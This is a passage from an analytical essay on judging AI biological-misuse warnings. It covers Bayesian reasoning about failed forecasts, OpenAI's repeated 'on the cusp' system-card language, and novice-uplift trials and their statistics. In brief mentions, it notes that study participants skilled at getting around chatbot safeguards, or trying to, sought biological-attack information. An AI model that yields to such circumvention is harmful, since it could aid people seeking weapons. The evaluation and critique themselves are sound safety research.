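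One reader expected the danger from AI to fall over time because he thought advanced AI would guard the systems that attackers wanted to hack, and that defenders had the advantage. Others disagreed, since an attacker needs to find only one weakness. The dispute shows that hazard could rise for a while and then fall, which Alexander's drug example doesn't allow for. The same reader observed that even water is toxic in a large enough quantity, and that someone who worried about a drug only as toxic as water would be wrong. The existence of a dangerous level matters only if people are likely to reach it.

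Other objections are weaker, or apply less to misuse. One reader argued that survival is poor evidence against an extinction risk, because nobody would be left to notice an extinction. But even a terrible terrorist attack would leave plenty of people to notice it. Another reader pointed out that caution does harm too, for example by delaying cures. This is true, but it affects whether a precaution is worth taking, not how far belief in the warning should fall.

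A critic of the essay took for granted that some predictions of AI danger had failed but admitted, when asked, that he had no idea where to find them. The essay doesn't identify any either. It describes unnamed people complaining that AI safety advocates panicked over models trained with 10²³ floating-point operations, then 10²⁴, then 10²⁵. A floating-point operation is a single step of arithmetic, and the total number used in training is a rough measure of a model's size.

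The last of these figures, which refers to the Californian AI safety bill SB 1047, is ten times too low. According to Alexander, the bill covered any AI above 10²⁵ operations, a little more than the biggest models then in existence. The bill's text, archived in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), sets the threshold at more than 10²⁶ operations and a training cost above $100 million. A California Assembly analysis gives the same threshold. The bill did contain a figure of 3 × 10²⁵, but it applied only to developers who spent more than $10 million adapting a model already above the main threshold.

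The mistake doesn't undermine his reasoning about probability, but it makes the bill look more like a false alarm than it was. Supporters of the bill wrote in *What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?* that the models it covered "would be substantially more powerful than any model that exists today". The bill required developers to assess, before releasing such a model, whether it could cause or materially enable mass casualties or comparable harm. That requirement was a precaution rather than a forecast, so years without such harm don't refute it. CalMatters' *SB 1047* (2024) lists the bill as failed after the governor vetoed it that September.

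### Why the next model can be riskier while the warning gets weaker

A person who has waited in vain for something often feels both that it must come soon and that it may not come at all. Both feelings can be correct. *The Ups and Downs of the Hope Function In a Fruitless Search* (Falk, Lipson and Konold, 1994) explains why with the example of a search for a letter. There is an 80% chance that the letter is in a desk with eight drawers, and if it is there, it is equally likely to be in any of them. With each empty drawer the person opens, the chance that the letter is in the desk falls, but the chance that it is in the next drawer rises.

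The same mathematics applies to a threat that may or may not be real. Let *p* be the initial chance that it is real and *n* the number of generations in which it could appear, all equally likely. After *k* quiet generations:

Chance that the threat is real = *p*(*n* − *k*) / (*n* − *kp*)

Chance that it appears in the next generation = *p* / (*n* − *kp*)

Suppose the threat has a 50% chance of being real and, if real, will appear in one of the next five generations.

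| Quiet generations so far | Chance that the threat is real | Chance that it appears in the next generation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 10% |
| 1 | 44.4% | 11.1% |
| 2 | 37.5% | 12.5% |
| 3 | 28.6% | 14.3% |
| 4 | 16.7% | 16.7% |
| 5 | 0% | 0% |

Ten boxes, one of which contains a ball, make this easier to see. Five boxes stand for the five generations, and the other five stand for the possibility that the threat isn't real. Each quiet generation removes one generation box, so after four of them, six boxes remain and only one is a generation. The chance that the ball is in that box has risen from one in ten to one in six because there are fewer boxes, but the chance that the threat is real has fallen from one in two to one in six.

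After four generations of models without the predicted harm, a person who says "the danger is greater now than ever" and a critic who says the warning is much weaker than it was can both be right, because they are talking about different probabilities. The first matters for deciding what to do about the next model, and the second for deciding how far to trust the theory behind the warning.

People find this very hard. Falk and colleagues gave 61 students problems about the desk and about a late-night bus that might have stopped running. Only 12 saw both that the overall chance falls and that the immediate chance rises, and nobody who had to give numbers got a full set right. The most common mistake was to keep one of the two probabilities fixed. One student wrote, "The probability that the letter is in the desk is 80%, and that's it!" The researchers thought students treated the probability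 as a property of the desk, like its colour, rather than a description of what the searcher knew.

The researchers then tried a version with ten drawers, two of them locked, which works like the ten boxes above. In their larger survey, students got 56% of these problems right, but none of the 109 students then solved the bus problem, which has the same structure. So someone who understands how an empty drawer should lower the odds that a search will succeed may still not see how a year without an incident should lower belief in a warning.

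The overall chance does stay fixed when someone starts out certain. In an example that Falk and colleagues discuss, Sherlock Holmes is certain that a pearl is inside one of six plaster busts. As he smashes them one by one, his confidence that the pearl is in the next one rises, reaching 100% with the last. His confidence that one of the six contains the pearl stays at 100% throughout, however many turn out to be empty. Someone who treats dangerous AI as inevitable is in the same position, except that Holmes would have had to admit his mistake if all six busts were empty.

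### Starting the clock again

The most important formal error in not-yet reasoning is restarting the full waiting period after each miss. In the example above, a person who has seen one quiet generation should give the threat a 44.4% chance of being real, with four generations left in which it could appear. If they instead say it will come "within the next five generations" and keep their belief at 50%, they are back in the first row of the table. They can do this after every miss, and twenty generations later they will still give the threat a 50% chance of being real and a 10% chance of appearing in the next generation.

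Each of their statements can sound reasonable on its own. A 50% chance of a threat within five generations may be a fair estimate for somebody who has just started thinking about the question. Readers can see the error only by comparing the statement with earlier ones, which is why dated records of old warnings are useful.

New evidence can justify a new window, and Bayes' rule shows how strong that evidence has to be. After one quiet generation, returning belief to 50% requires evidence that is 1.25 times as likely if the threat is real as if it isn't. After four, the evidence has to be five times as likely. A good trial that found large uplift might be strong enough. The release of a more powerful model usually isn't, because the original warning already assumed that models would improve.

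Repeating the same waiting time is not always an error, though. If the hazard is a constant 20% per generation, the average remaining wait is five generations, however long one has already waited. A person could therefore say "about five generations away, if it is coming at all" for decades without contradicting themselves. But they should become less confident that it is coming at all. Ten quiet generations should reduce a belief of 50% to just under 10%. Someone who repeats the waiting time and also keeps the original belief has failed to treat those quiet generations as evidence.

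We can ask anyone who says that the next model will be the dangerous one whether their confidence in the threat itself has fallen since they last said so. If it hasn't, we can ask what they learned in between that offset the failed prediction. This test is stricter than Lakatos's, which asks whether a revised theory predicts anything new, because it applies even when the revision is testable.

### Retreating to a small probability

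People can also defend a warning by lowering the probability they attach to it. After several years without an attack, someone who once called one likely may say that even a 1% chance would justify preparing for it. This could well be true, but it makes the warning almost impossible to refute by waiting.

This is fine if the person said 1% from the beginning, but not if they changed the number after the result. According to the first table, someone who claimed a hazard of 50% should have 11% belief left after three quiet generations. If they now say they only ever meant 2%, they can claim 48.5%. This lets them get the attention that a confident warning attracts while lowering their belief only as much as a cautious one requires.

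The philosopher David Thorstad has criticised a similar move in arguments for longtermism, the view that improving the far future should be a leading moral priority. Some of these arguments depend on the claim that the risk of human extinction is unusually high now but will soon become very low and stay low for a very long time. Thorstad thinks this claim is implausible from the outset and that its supporters haven't offered enough evidence for it. Some supporters answer that even a 1% chance of its being true would be enough to support their argument, because so many future lives are at stake. He calls this reply the "nontrivial probability gambit", because they assign a probability without adding evidence.

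Thorstad has three main objections. First, anyone can invent a scenario with enormous stakes, such as one in which everybody has to listen to Christmas carols forever, and no one thinks that such a scenario deserves 1%. Second, most detailed claims about the distant future must have tiny probabilities because they contradict one another. Third, a person who answers several separate doubts with a small probability has to multiply those probabilities, so five independent doubts answered with 10% each leave one chance in 100,000.

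Richard Yetter Chappell, a philosopher whom Thorstad had used as an example, replied in the comments that when the stakes are very high, dismissing a claim requires showing that its probability is negligible, not just that it is probably false. A house fire is unlikely, for example, but people are right to insure against it. Chappell said he hadn't been trying to establish a figure of 1%. He added that people can reasonably start from different probabilities, and that Thorstad couldn't treat his own as the default and demand that everyone else prove theirs. Another commenter thought the carols were a poor comparison, since nobody has argued for them, whereas people have given reasons to think extinction risk might fall.

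Chappell is right about the logic, but as Thorstad points out, the logic doesn't supply the number, and neither of them can get it from ignorance alone. In *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* (2023), Alexander attacked the argument that AI will be fine because nobody knows what it will do. He suggested that total uncertainty about a statement should mean a probability of 50%. That rule can't apply to every detailed warning, because three incompatible warnings would then have a total probability of 150%. Past cases don't settle the number either. Alexander noted that one can get a risk of about 0% by counting a hundred major inventions that didn't wipe out humanity, or about 100% by counting a dozen cases in which a more intelligent species replaced its predecessor.

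Misuse warnings are easier to check than claims about the next million years. Researchers can test whether a model helps novices, historians can count how many groups have tried to build biological weapons, and developers can record how many suspicious users they catch. So Thorstad's demand for evidence is reasonable here, and people who issue these warnings can meet it. Whether they do matters a lot, because how much a precaution is worth depends on the probability of disaster. If a measure would be worth up to $5 billion when that probability is 50%, it is worth up to $100 million at 1%, and only $1 million at 0.01%.

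## The claim that the next model will be the dangerous one

OpenAI has been warning about its own models since 2019. With each major release, it publishes a system card describing the model's abilities and safety, so anyone can compare a warning with what the company said about the next model. OpenAI dropped its first warning within a year. It has kept renewing its warning about biology and still doesn't know whether that warning has come true.

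### From GPT-2 to "on the cusp"

OpenAI released only a small version of GPT-2 in February 2019. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far. Holding the model back was a precaution, so the lack of evidence didn't prove that decision wrong, but OpenAI treated it as a reason to go ahead. Someone determined to defend the warning about misuse could have argued that the smaller versions were too weak to be worth misusing, but OpenAI didn't argue this and dropped the warning for GPT-2.

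The biology warnings are about a different harm from the GPT-2 warning, so they form a separate series. We can start with OpenAI's February 2025 system card for deep research, a tool that searches the web and writes reports. OpenAI wrote that several tests showed its models were "on the cusp" of being able to meaningfully help novices create known biological threats. It expected models to cross that threshold "in the near future" because their abilities were increasing rapidly, but it gave no date or probability.

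OpenAI renewed the forecast that June in *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025). It now expected upcoming models to reach "High", OpenAI's term for the level at which a model could give novices this kind of help. Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI warns its future models will have a higher risk of aiding bioweapons development*, reported that Johannes Heidecke, the company's head of safety systems, expected some successors to o3 to reach that level. OpenAI still placed o3 itself below High. The forecast was fairly easy to check because the successors were only weeks away.

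In July OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which carries out tasks on a user's behalf, and treated it as High. By the company's own classification, the June forecast came true within a month. But OpenAI described the classification as a precaution and wrote that it did not have "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. Fortune (2025) took the classification to mean that the model "can provide meaningful assistance" to novices, which is a stronger claim than OpenAI had made.

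OpenAI used almost the same words for GPT-5 in August. In December it again treated a new model, GPT-5.2, as High without definitive evidence. According to OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the GPT-5.2 models "remain on the cusp" of being able to help novices in this way.

OpenAI had therefore placed its models on the cusp in both February and December. If their abilities were increasing as rapidly as it said in February, they should have passed the threshold by December. Perhaps this ability grew more slowly than the others, or the models had been further from the threshold than OpenAI thought. Or perhaps the tests could not show which side of the threshold a model was on, and the models might have crossed it undetected. This last explanation seems the most likely, because the tests consisted of written questions, while the threshold concerns what a person can do with a model's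 help. The written tests also gave conflicting results. GPT-5.2 beat typical experts on troubleshooting questions in virology, but fell short of them on questions about correcting errors in published laboratory methods.

Readers can easily miss a renewal like this without the earlier document at hand. Transformer cited the December wording as an example of how quickly companies had "changed their tune" within a year. The classification and the safeguards that came with it had changed, but the phrase "on the cusp" was already ten months old.

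### What OpenAI says of its 2026 models

In 2026, OpenAI continued to classify its models as High in biology, including GPT-5.5, GPT-Rosalind-5.5 and, later, all three GPT-5.6 models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published in September, concludes that Astra should also "precautionarily" count as High, and adds that wet-lab studies, in which people do physical laboratory work, "may ultimately change this conclusion".

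That conclusion rests on four written tests, and Astra scored above OpenAI's warning level on three of them. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because Astra refused to answer many of the questions and OpenAI counted each refusal as correct to avoid underestimating the model. On a test of tacit knowledge, this raised Astra's score from 63% to 90%, against a warning level of 80%. Without the adjustment, Astra would have exceeded the warning level on only two tests. OpenAI also suspects that two of the tests have become too easy to be informative, and is considering retiring them.

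On the remaining test, which involved correcting errors in published methods, Astra scored 45%, even with its refusals counted as correct. That was below the warning level of 54%, which GPT-5.2 had also failed to reach nine months earlier. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risks, tested Astra before its release and also got mixed results. Astra set a new record on the Virology Capabilities Test and was better than its predecessor at reproducing biological AI models from published papers. But it did about as well as its predecessor on one test of knowledge about pathogens, and worse on another biology test. A newer model is usually more capable overall, but it may not be better at the particular ability that a warning is about.

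In cybersecurity, OpenAI did get a clear answer. In December 2025 it wrote that GPT-5.2 had no plausible chance of reaching High in that category. By September 2026 it had concluded that Astra was at Critical, the level above High. Its experts had watched Astra find unknown flaws in a widely used browser and, after 41 hours of work in total, use them to break into the official version. OpenAI could let the model carry out the dangerous task in a laboratory setting and then report the flaws to the software's maintainers. It can't ethically do the same with a biological weapon. The biology warning has stayed unresolved partly because a direct test would be dangerous, so the company's long uncertainty isn't by itself a sign of bad faith.

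OpenAI has applied stronger biological safeguards since July 2025, and it said beforehand that waiting for an attack before deciding on safeguards would be unacceptable. The criticism that the company always points to the next model is right about its claim that models can help novices, but wrong about its precautions.

Still, the precautionary classification leaves outsiders unable to tell from a High label whether tests found the ability or couldn't rule it out. The statement about wet-lab studies is an improvement, because it identifies a kind of evidence that could lead OpenAI to lower its classification. It would be much better if OpenAI also said how small an effect such a study would have to find.

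### Why trials are out of date when they appear

Wet-lab trials are the most direct evidence available on whether AI helps novices, but they are slow. A team of four needed more than a year to prepare and run the largest one. Four new frontier models came out during its eight weeks in the laboratory. By the time the results appeared in February 2026, six months after the last session, OpenAI had released GPT-5.2 and Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4.6. METR (2026), a research organisation whose staff helped run the trial, points out that companies usually have only days or a few weeks between finishing a model and planning its release.

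This delay matters more for reassuring results than for alarming ones. A finding that a model gives novices a lot of help probably applies to later models too, since developers rarely make their models worse at biology on purpose (leaving safeguards aside), but a finding of little help applies only to the models tested. Someone who believes that the next model will be dangerous can therefore accept every reassuring trial as accurate and still call it out of date. They will usually be right about that, which is why this form of the not-yet explanation is so hard to argue with.

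Two or three trials that used the same tasks with different generations of models would be harder to dismiss than one, because they would show how fast uplift is growing. If written test scores rose steeply between trials while novices in the laboratory hardly improved, that would be evidence against the next model being the dangerous one, even though every model in the series was old. METR proposes running such trials about twice a year, alongside the quick written tests that companies use for each release.

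Money seems to be a smaller obstacle than one might expect, and METR considers it harder to find people who can organise the work. The trial cost $1.9 million, compared with an estimated $0.4 million for the Virology Capabilities Test and $2.9 million for another well-known set of biology questions. Adding another model to a trial costs little once the participants are there.

METR's proposal depends on being able to correct mistakes. If a trial finds a problem six months after release, a developer can tighten the safeguards on a model that runs on its own computers, but not on an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. For open-weight models, a late result is much less useful for protection, though it is just as useful for judging whether the warning was right.

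### The Active Site trial

Active Site, a nonprofit that measures what AI can do in biology, ran the trial with 153 novices mentioned earlier as evidence for the not-yet explanation. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the results. Most participants were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and the other 76 to use the internet without AI.

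Participants worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions between late June and late August 2025. They attempted five tasks with low-risk materials. Three of these, the core tasks, together modelled the work of building a virus. The developers' safety classifiers, which normally block dangerous requests, were off. The people who judged the results didn't know which group a sample came from. The team had registered in advance that its main measure would be how many people in each group completed all three core tasks.

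Four of the 77 people with AI succeeded (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The *P* value was 0.759, which means that if AI made no difference, the AI group would do at least this well about 76% of the time. The main measure therefore showed no sign of uplift. But so few people succeeded that, as Active Site itself notes, one or two lucky participants can swing the result. With two more successes, the AI group would have come out ahead.

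Other measures looked somewhat better for AI. The AI group succeeded more often on four of the five tasks. The biggest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without it, just short of statistical significance. When the researchers split the tasks into 22 steps, the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. This is weaker evidence than the count suggests, because the steps build on one another and a few people who got further would raise the rates for many steps at once.

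The researchers also combined the results of all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI makes a novice 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. AI might therefore reduce success by about a quarter or multiply it by more than two and a half, but the best guess is a modest benefit. The researchers chose this analysis after seeing how few people had completed the tasks, so it deserves less weight than the measure they registered in advance.

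The trial was too small to reliably detect an effect of the size it found. When planning it, the researchers assumed that 18.8% of people would complete the core tasks without AI and 40.4% with it. A separate group of subject experts and superforecasters (people with a strong record of predicting events) expected lower rates, but also thought AI would more than double the success rate.

| Completing all three core tasks | With AI | Internet only |
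|---|---|---|
| Assumed when planning the trial | 40.4% | 18.8% |
| Forecast by experts and superforecasters | 27.0% | 12.0% |
| Result | 5.2% | 6.6% |

With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting an effect that doubled the odds of completing the core tasks, and a 73% chance of detecting one that tripled them. Even a doubling would matter a lot if it also held for real weapons work.

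The trial had too little statistical power to measure the difference between the groups well, but it could still test the forecast that 27% of the people with AI would complete the core tasks. At that rate, about 21 of the 77 should have succeeded. Only four did, and the chance of four or fewer successes would have been about one in a million. The 12% forecast for the other group was much closer. About nine people should have succeeded and five did, and five or fewer would happen by chance about 9% of the time. The trial therefore refuted the prediction that mid-2025 models would get a quarter of novices through these tasks in eight weeks, although it couldn't settle whether the models helped a little.

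METR reports that the result surprised most of the experts and superforecasters, and that several people lowered their estimates of current risk somewhat. They were right to do so, because they had made a numerical prediction and it had failed, which they could learn without waiting for an attack.

Hong and colleagues acknowledge the limits of their result. Participants didn't have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, and they worked on separate tasks instead of one continuous project, so the trial left out some of the difficulties of a real plot. But a real attacker might have longer than eight weeks. The researchers also warn that newer models and more practised users could do better, and they caution against treating the result as a worst-case estimate. These limits are sensible, but the warning about newer models is also the not-yet explanation. It is more than an excuse only if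 the models really were what held people back.

Other explanations were possible. The participants may have been poor at using AI, since 40% of those who had it never uploaded an image for the model to examine. But people who used AI more did no better at growing cells, the one task with enough successes for the researchers to check this. The work may also depend on skills that are hard to teach through text. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. People in the AI group considered AI less helpful at the end than they had in the second week, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped them.

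Most of the biosecurity experts Transformer interviewed worried more about sophisticated actors than about novices, but this trial tested a different claim.

### Checking whether the models were too weak

If the models were too weak, the trial's records should contain bad advice on points that mattered, and newer models should give better advice on the same points. If lack of hands-on skill was the only barrier, the advice should have been mostly sound, and participants should have failed when they tried to carry it out. Checking this doesn't require a new trial, because Active Site kept the participants' laboratory notebooks and their conversations with the models.

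In November 2026, researchers from SecureBio and RAND published such a check, *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak, Admans et al., 2026). The paper looks closely at one core task in which participants had to choose the right materials before starting the physical work. The choice required only information that was already on the computer, so AI should have been particularly useful for it.

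The original analysis suggested that choosing materials had caused little trouble. Of the 77 people with AI, 60 requested materials, and 56 of these requested the correct ones. Only 12 people completed the task, so most of the failures seemed to come from the physical work. But many participants had requested several materials that included the correct ones. Rodriguez and colleagues checked the notebooks and found that 27 people had used the wrong materials in their last attempt. Four more had chosen the right materials but the wrong method.

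This changes where the 77 people failed:

| What happened to people in the AI group | Number |
|---|---|
| Never requested materials | 17 |
| Used the wrong materials | 27 |
| Used the right materials with the wrong method | 4 |
| Made the right choices but failed in the physical work | 17 |
| Completed the task | 12 |

On the original count, 12 of the 56 people who seemed to have chosen correctly succeeded, or 21%. On the new count it was 12 of 29, or 41%. The physical work was therefore probably less of a barrier than it had seemed, but it was still a barrier, since more than half of those who chose correctly failed. The 41% is likely too high for everybody else, since people who chose correctly may have been more careful or more able in general. Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that those who chose wrongly might have failed later anyway.

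They also found that the mid-2025 models had made several consequential mistakes that 2026 models no longer make, and that the older models handled badly written questions much worse. Novices often don't know what to ask, so some of what looked like a lack of skill in using AI may also have been a weakness of the models.

The explanation that the models were too weak has therefore passed a test it could have failed, for example if the transcripts had shown sound advice throughout, or if the 2026 models had repeated the same mistakes. The evidence doesn't depend on whether anyone has carried out an attack, so it isn't circular. In Lakatos's terms, this rescue led people to look for and find something new.

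But the test is limited because Rodriguez and colleagues already knew the trial's result when they looked for reasons, which makes finding one that fits more likely. The 27 people were also all in the AI group. Measuring how much the bad advice reduced uplift would require comparing them with people who had no AI, and those people completed the same task at a slightly higher rate, 18% against 16%. Bad advice may have cancelled out the benefit of good advice, or choosing the materials may have been hard for everyone.

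More importantly, better advice does not necessarily mean greater uplift. The reanalysis suggests that a trial with newer models could find a larger effect, but as of early December 2026, no published wet-lab trial has shown that newer models help novices more than the mid-2025 models did. Anyone who cites the reanalysis as proof that 2026 models are dangerous in novices' hands is treating a prediction as a result.

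The next trial will need to be large enough to test this claim. If about 6.6% of novices can complete the core tasks without AI, a trial would need roughly 250 to 300 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that AI doubles this rate. A repeat with 77 per group would have about the same chance of detecting a rise of 15 percentage points, the uplift forecasters expected the first time. But it would probably miss a doubling again. People who expect the newer models to make a big difference should say beforehand which of these effects they predict. Otherwise, after another small, inconclusive trial, they could say that the 2026 models were too weak as well.

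## Changing what counts as uplift

Even a large trial of newer models wouldn't settle every argument, because people could disagree about what it measured. Anyone who measures uplift has to choose five settings.

| Setting | Some of the options | How the choice can change the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Person | Novice, student, trained biologist | A biologist may benefit from advice that a novice can't follow |
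| Baseline | No tools, the internet, an older AI model | A model may be far better than a search engine but no better than last year's model |
| Task | Answering questions, planning, laboratory work | Good answers may not lead to good laboratory work |
| Outcome | Average score, finished tasks, time taken | People may work faster without finishing more often |
| Scale | A ratio or a difference | A rise from 1% to 3% is a tripling, but also only two percentage points |

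Each of these options is reasonable for some purpose. But switching options after getting an unwelcome result is a problem, because it can reverse the conclusion while sounding like a clarification.

Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, define uplift as performance with AI divided by performance without it, so a ratio of 1 means AI made no difference. Their list of published results shows how much the ratio can vary for a single model. When people drafted plans for acquiring a biological weapon, Anthropic reported a ratio of 2.1 in its document on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but 1.5 for the same model in a later document. The model's ratio was 1.32 on a task about reconstructing a virus. These ratios probably differ because of chance and variation in the participants, tasks and scoring.

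### The first studies with a baseline

In a 2023 exercise, three small groups of students with no scientific training used chatbots to gather information for a biological attack. The researchers concluded that such models would make pandemic-class agents widely accessible. But Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2024) point out in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* that the exercise did not compare the chatbots with what people could find on the internet, so it showed that chatbots could provide some information but did not establish any uplift. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) had already set a stricter standard, under which a model's capabilities count as dangerous only if they significantly increase the risk over what people could do without the model.

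Two studies published in January 2024 included the missing baseline. One of them, *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024), tested chatbots from summer 2023 for the American research organisation RAND. Its main comparison involved twelve teams of three researchers who played the attackers in fictional scenarios. Four teams had only the internet, and the other eight also had one of two chatbots. Each team had seven weeks, with up to 80 hours of work per person, to write a plan. Experts scored each plan from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless) for biology and for operations, and the study combined the two scores.

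The plans averaged 3.30 with AI and 3.52 without it, a difference that chance could easily explain (*P* = 0.64). None of the plans was satisfactory.

A different choice of settings could easily have changed the verdict. One of the chatbots refused many detailed questions, and its users often went back to Google. They scored lower than the internet-only teams on biology in three of the four scenarios, but on operations they scored higher in three scenarios and the same in the other. Someone who decided afterwards that operations were the real barrier could have used the same plans to report uplift from this chatbot. Neither pattern is strong evidence, because each scenario had only one team per chatbot.

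Who was on a team seemed to matter more than whether the team had AI. In a side experiment, two teams with little experience of biology or chatbots produced two of the three worst plans, even though they had AI. A team skilled at getting around chatbots' safeguards produced the best plan, but it seemed to succeed on the biology mainly by reading scientific papers carefully.

Mouton and colleagues concluded that planning a biological attack lay beyond the models' "capability frontier". They acknowledged that they had not measured how far beyond, and they recommended monitoring future models. Without that measurement, their result couldn't help anyone predict which later model would be capable of it. The refusals also make it hard to tell whether one of the chatbots was too weak or its safeguards had worked.

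People can drop these qualifications when they repeat a result. Walsh (2024), in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, quotes RAND as concluding that language models "do not increase the risk" of a biological attack by non-state groups or individuals. That wording omits the models tested and the date. A year later, another RAND publication, *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey, 2025), concluded that models could already guide motivated users to develop such weapons. Both conclusions could be true, because the two papers concern different models and guiding someone is different from helping them more than the internet would.

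OpenAI's study from the same month, *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024), tested individuals instead of teams. Its 100 participants were 50 biologists with PhDs and 50 students. Half of each group could use GPT-4 as well as the internet. Participants had up to five hours to answer questions about five stages of creating a biological threat, and experts scored their answers out of 10.

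GPT-4 raised the average accuracy score by 0.88 points for the biologists and 0.25 for the students. Neither increase was statistically significant after OpenAI corrected for multiple comparisons, which reduces false alarms but makes real effects easier to miss. In a footnote, OpenAI acknowledged that the result would have been significant if it had tested only total accuracy. Whether the study found "significant uplift" therefore depended on which outcomes OpenAI tested. Total accuracy would have been a sensible choice beforehand, though it would be wrong to pick it after seeing the data.

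The study also seems to show that experts gained more than students, but the two groups used different versions of the model. The experts had a research version that answered dangerous questions directly, while the students had the public version and spent some of their time trying to get around its safeguards.

OpenAI wrote that future systems might provide "sizable benefits to malicious actors", but admitted that it didn't know how large an increase in access to information would be dangerous. The admission matters more for the not-yet explanation, because if nobody has said what size of effect would be worrying, people can call an increase of 0.88 points reassuring this year and alarming the next.

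Vaccaro and colleagues want researchers to register their trials beforehand and plan for the smallest effect that would be a safety concern. They also want claims of safety to rest on evidence that the effect is below a limit set in advance, since "no significant difference" may only mean that the trial was small. These are good rules, but their example of the smallest worrying effect is a ratio of 5. The highest ratio they list is 2.5, for Claude Opus 4, so none of the reported ratios would be worrying by that standard. If the standard were a doubling, several would come close to it or exceed it.

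### Four times as accurate

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, published in February 2026 by Zhang, Knight and colleagues, reported a much larger effect among novices doing biology tasks on a computer. Ten people without a scientific background answered written questions, sometimes with AI and sometimes with only the internet. Another 47 people with scientific or technical backgrounds worked on longer coding tasks, each either with AI or with only the internet. The models available included o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the longest task allowed up to 13 hours.

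The paper's headline result was that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices without it, with a 95% interval from 2.63 to 6.87. But the paper also gives the underlying accuracy rates, about 5% without AI and just over 17% with it, and their ratio is about 3.4.

The likely explanation is that 4.16 is an odds ratio, which is how the paper describes the interval. The odds of a correct answer are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong. For example, rates of 4.8% and 17.3% would fit the rounded figures, and they give

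Odds ratio = (0.173 / 0.827) / (0.048 / 0.952) ≈ 4.15

Ratio of accuracy = 0.173 / 0.048 ≈ 3.6

So novices with AI were probably about three and a half times as accurate as those without it, rather than more than four times. That is still a large effect. Someone who wanted it to sound smaller could say just as correctly that accuracy rose by about 12 percentage points, or that people with AI still got more than four out of five answers wrong.

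The results for individual tasks show how the scale can also change which effect looks largest.

| Task | Score with internet only | Score with AI | Ratio | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 5.1% | 27.7% | 5.4 | 22.6 |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 10.4% | 41.3% | 4.0 | 30.9 |
| A coding task on gene fragments | 16.7% | 77.8% | 4.7 | 61.1 |
| A long virology task | 58.2% | 53.4% | 0.9 | −4.8 |

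The paper's introduction calls the roughly fourfold rise on the pathogen test the most extreme case, but the virology test and the coding task both had higher ratios. The coding task also had a much larger difference.

The result in the last row depends on the baseline. Zhang and colleagues gave everyone working on the long virology task the main scientific paper they needed, and they suspect this is why AI didn't help. If much of AI's help to a novice is finding the right paper, giving the paper to both groups removes that part of the uplift. The task had other problems, including a missing section in the instructions, so the result is weak evidence that AI can't help with long projects.

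Novices with AI also outscored experts on three of the four tests with expert scores available. On the virology test, they scored 27.7% and the experts 22.2%. But the experts had 15 to 30 minutes for each question, while the novices had up to 90 minutes. The novices may well have done better with equal time too, but the study can't show this.

A difference is usually more useful than a ratio for estimating danger. If a million people might attempt something and AI raises their chance of success from 5% to 17%, 120,000 more of them become capable of it. If AI raises their chance from 0.005% to 0.017%, the ratio is the same but only 120 more become capable. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) makes this point by comparing a 5% increase in deaths from heart attacks with a 5% increase in deaths from shark attacks.

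Ratios also fail when nobody succeeds without AI, since dividing by zero makes the uplift infinite. Vaccaro and colleagues treat an infinite ratio as a sign that AI has given people an entirely new ability, which calls for the highest level of scrutiny. This would make sense if the true success rate without AI were zero, but in a small trial the observed rate could be zero by chance. Suppose AI makes no difference and each person has a 2% chance of success. In a trial with 77 people in the AI group and 76 in the other, there is a 17% chance that at least one person succeeds with AI and nobody does without it.

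Scores on an arbitrary scale have a similar problem. On RAND's scale from 1 to 9, a plan that scores 4 has twice the score of a plan that scores 2. If the scale ran from 0 to 8, the same plans would score 3 and 1, and the ratio would be three. Comparing ratios from different studies is therefore risky, though Vaccaro and colleagues consider such comparisons one of the ratio's advantages.

The choice of task matters most in this study. Active Site's trial used models from the same period but found no significant uplift in laboratory work. People can therefore cite the computer study to claim that AI already gives novices dangerous help, or the laboratory trial to deny it. The laboratory trial is better evidence about whether novices can make something, and Zhang and colleagues call the effect on physical laboratory work an urgent open question. Their result shows that one barrier is lower,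 but it doesn't show that the prediction that failed in the laboratory was right.

### Whether novices were the wrong people to test

After the Active Site trial, some people who were worried about AI and biology argued that it had tested the wrong group. They said experts will benefit from AI before novices do, because experts know what to ask and can recognise a bad answer. They added that past attackers often had scientific training, and that what tends to hold such people back is a few specific gaps in their knowledge, which AI is well suited to fill. If this is right, AI could make some people dangerous long before a trial with novices shows any effect.

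History gives this argument some support. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had members with graduate degrees, but its attempt to use botulinum toxin failed, according to Mouton and colleagues, because it didn't understand the bacterium. The FBI concluded that a senior researcher at a US Army laboratory had sent the 2001 anthrax letters. But there are few cases. Mouton and colleagues count 36 terrorist attacks with biological weapons in 50 years, with a median death toll of zero.

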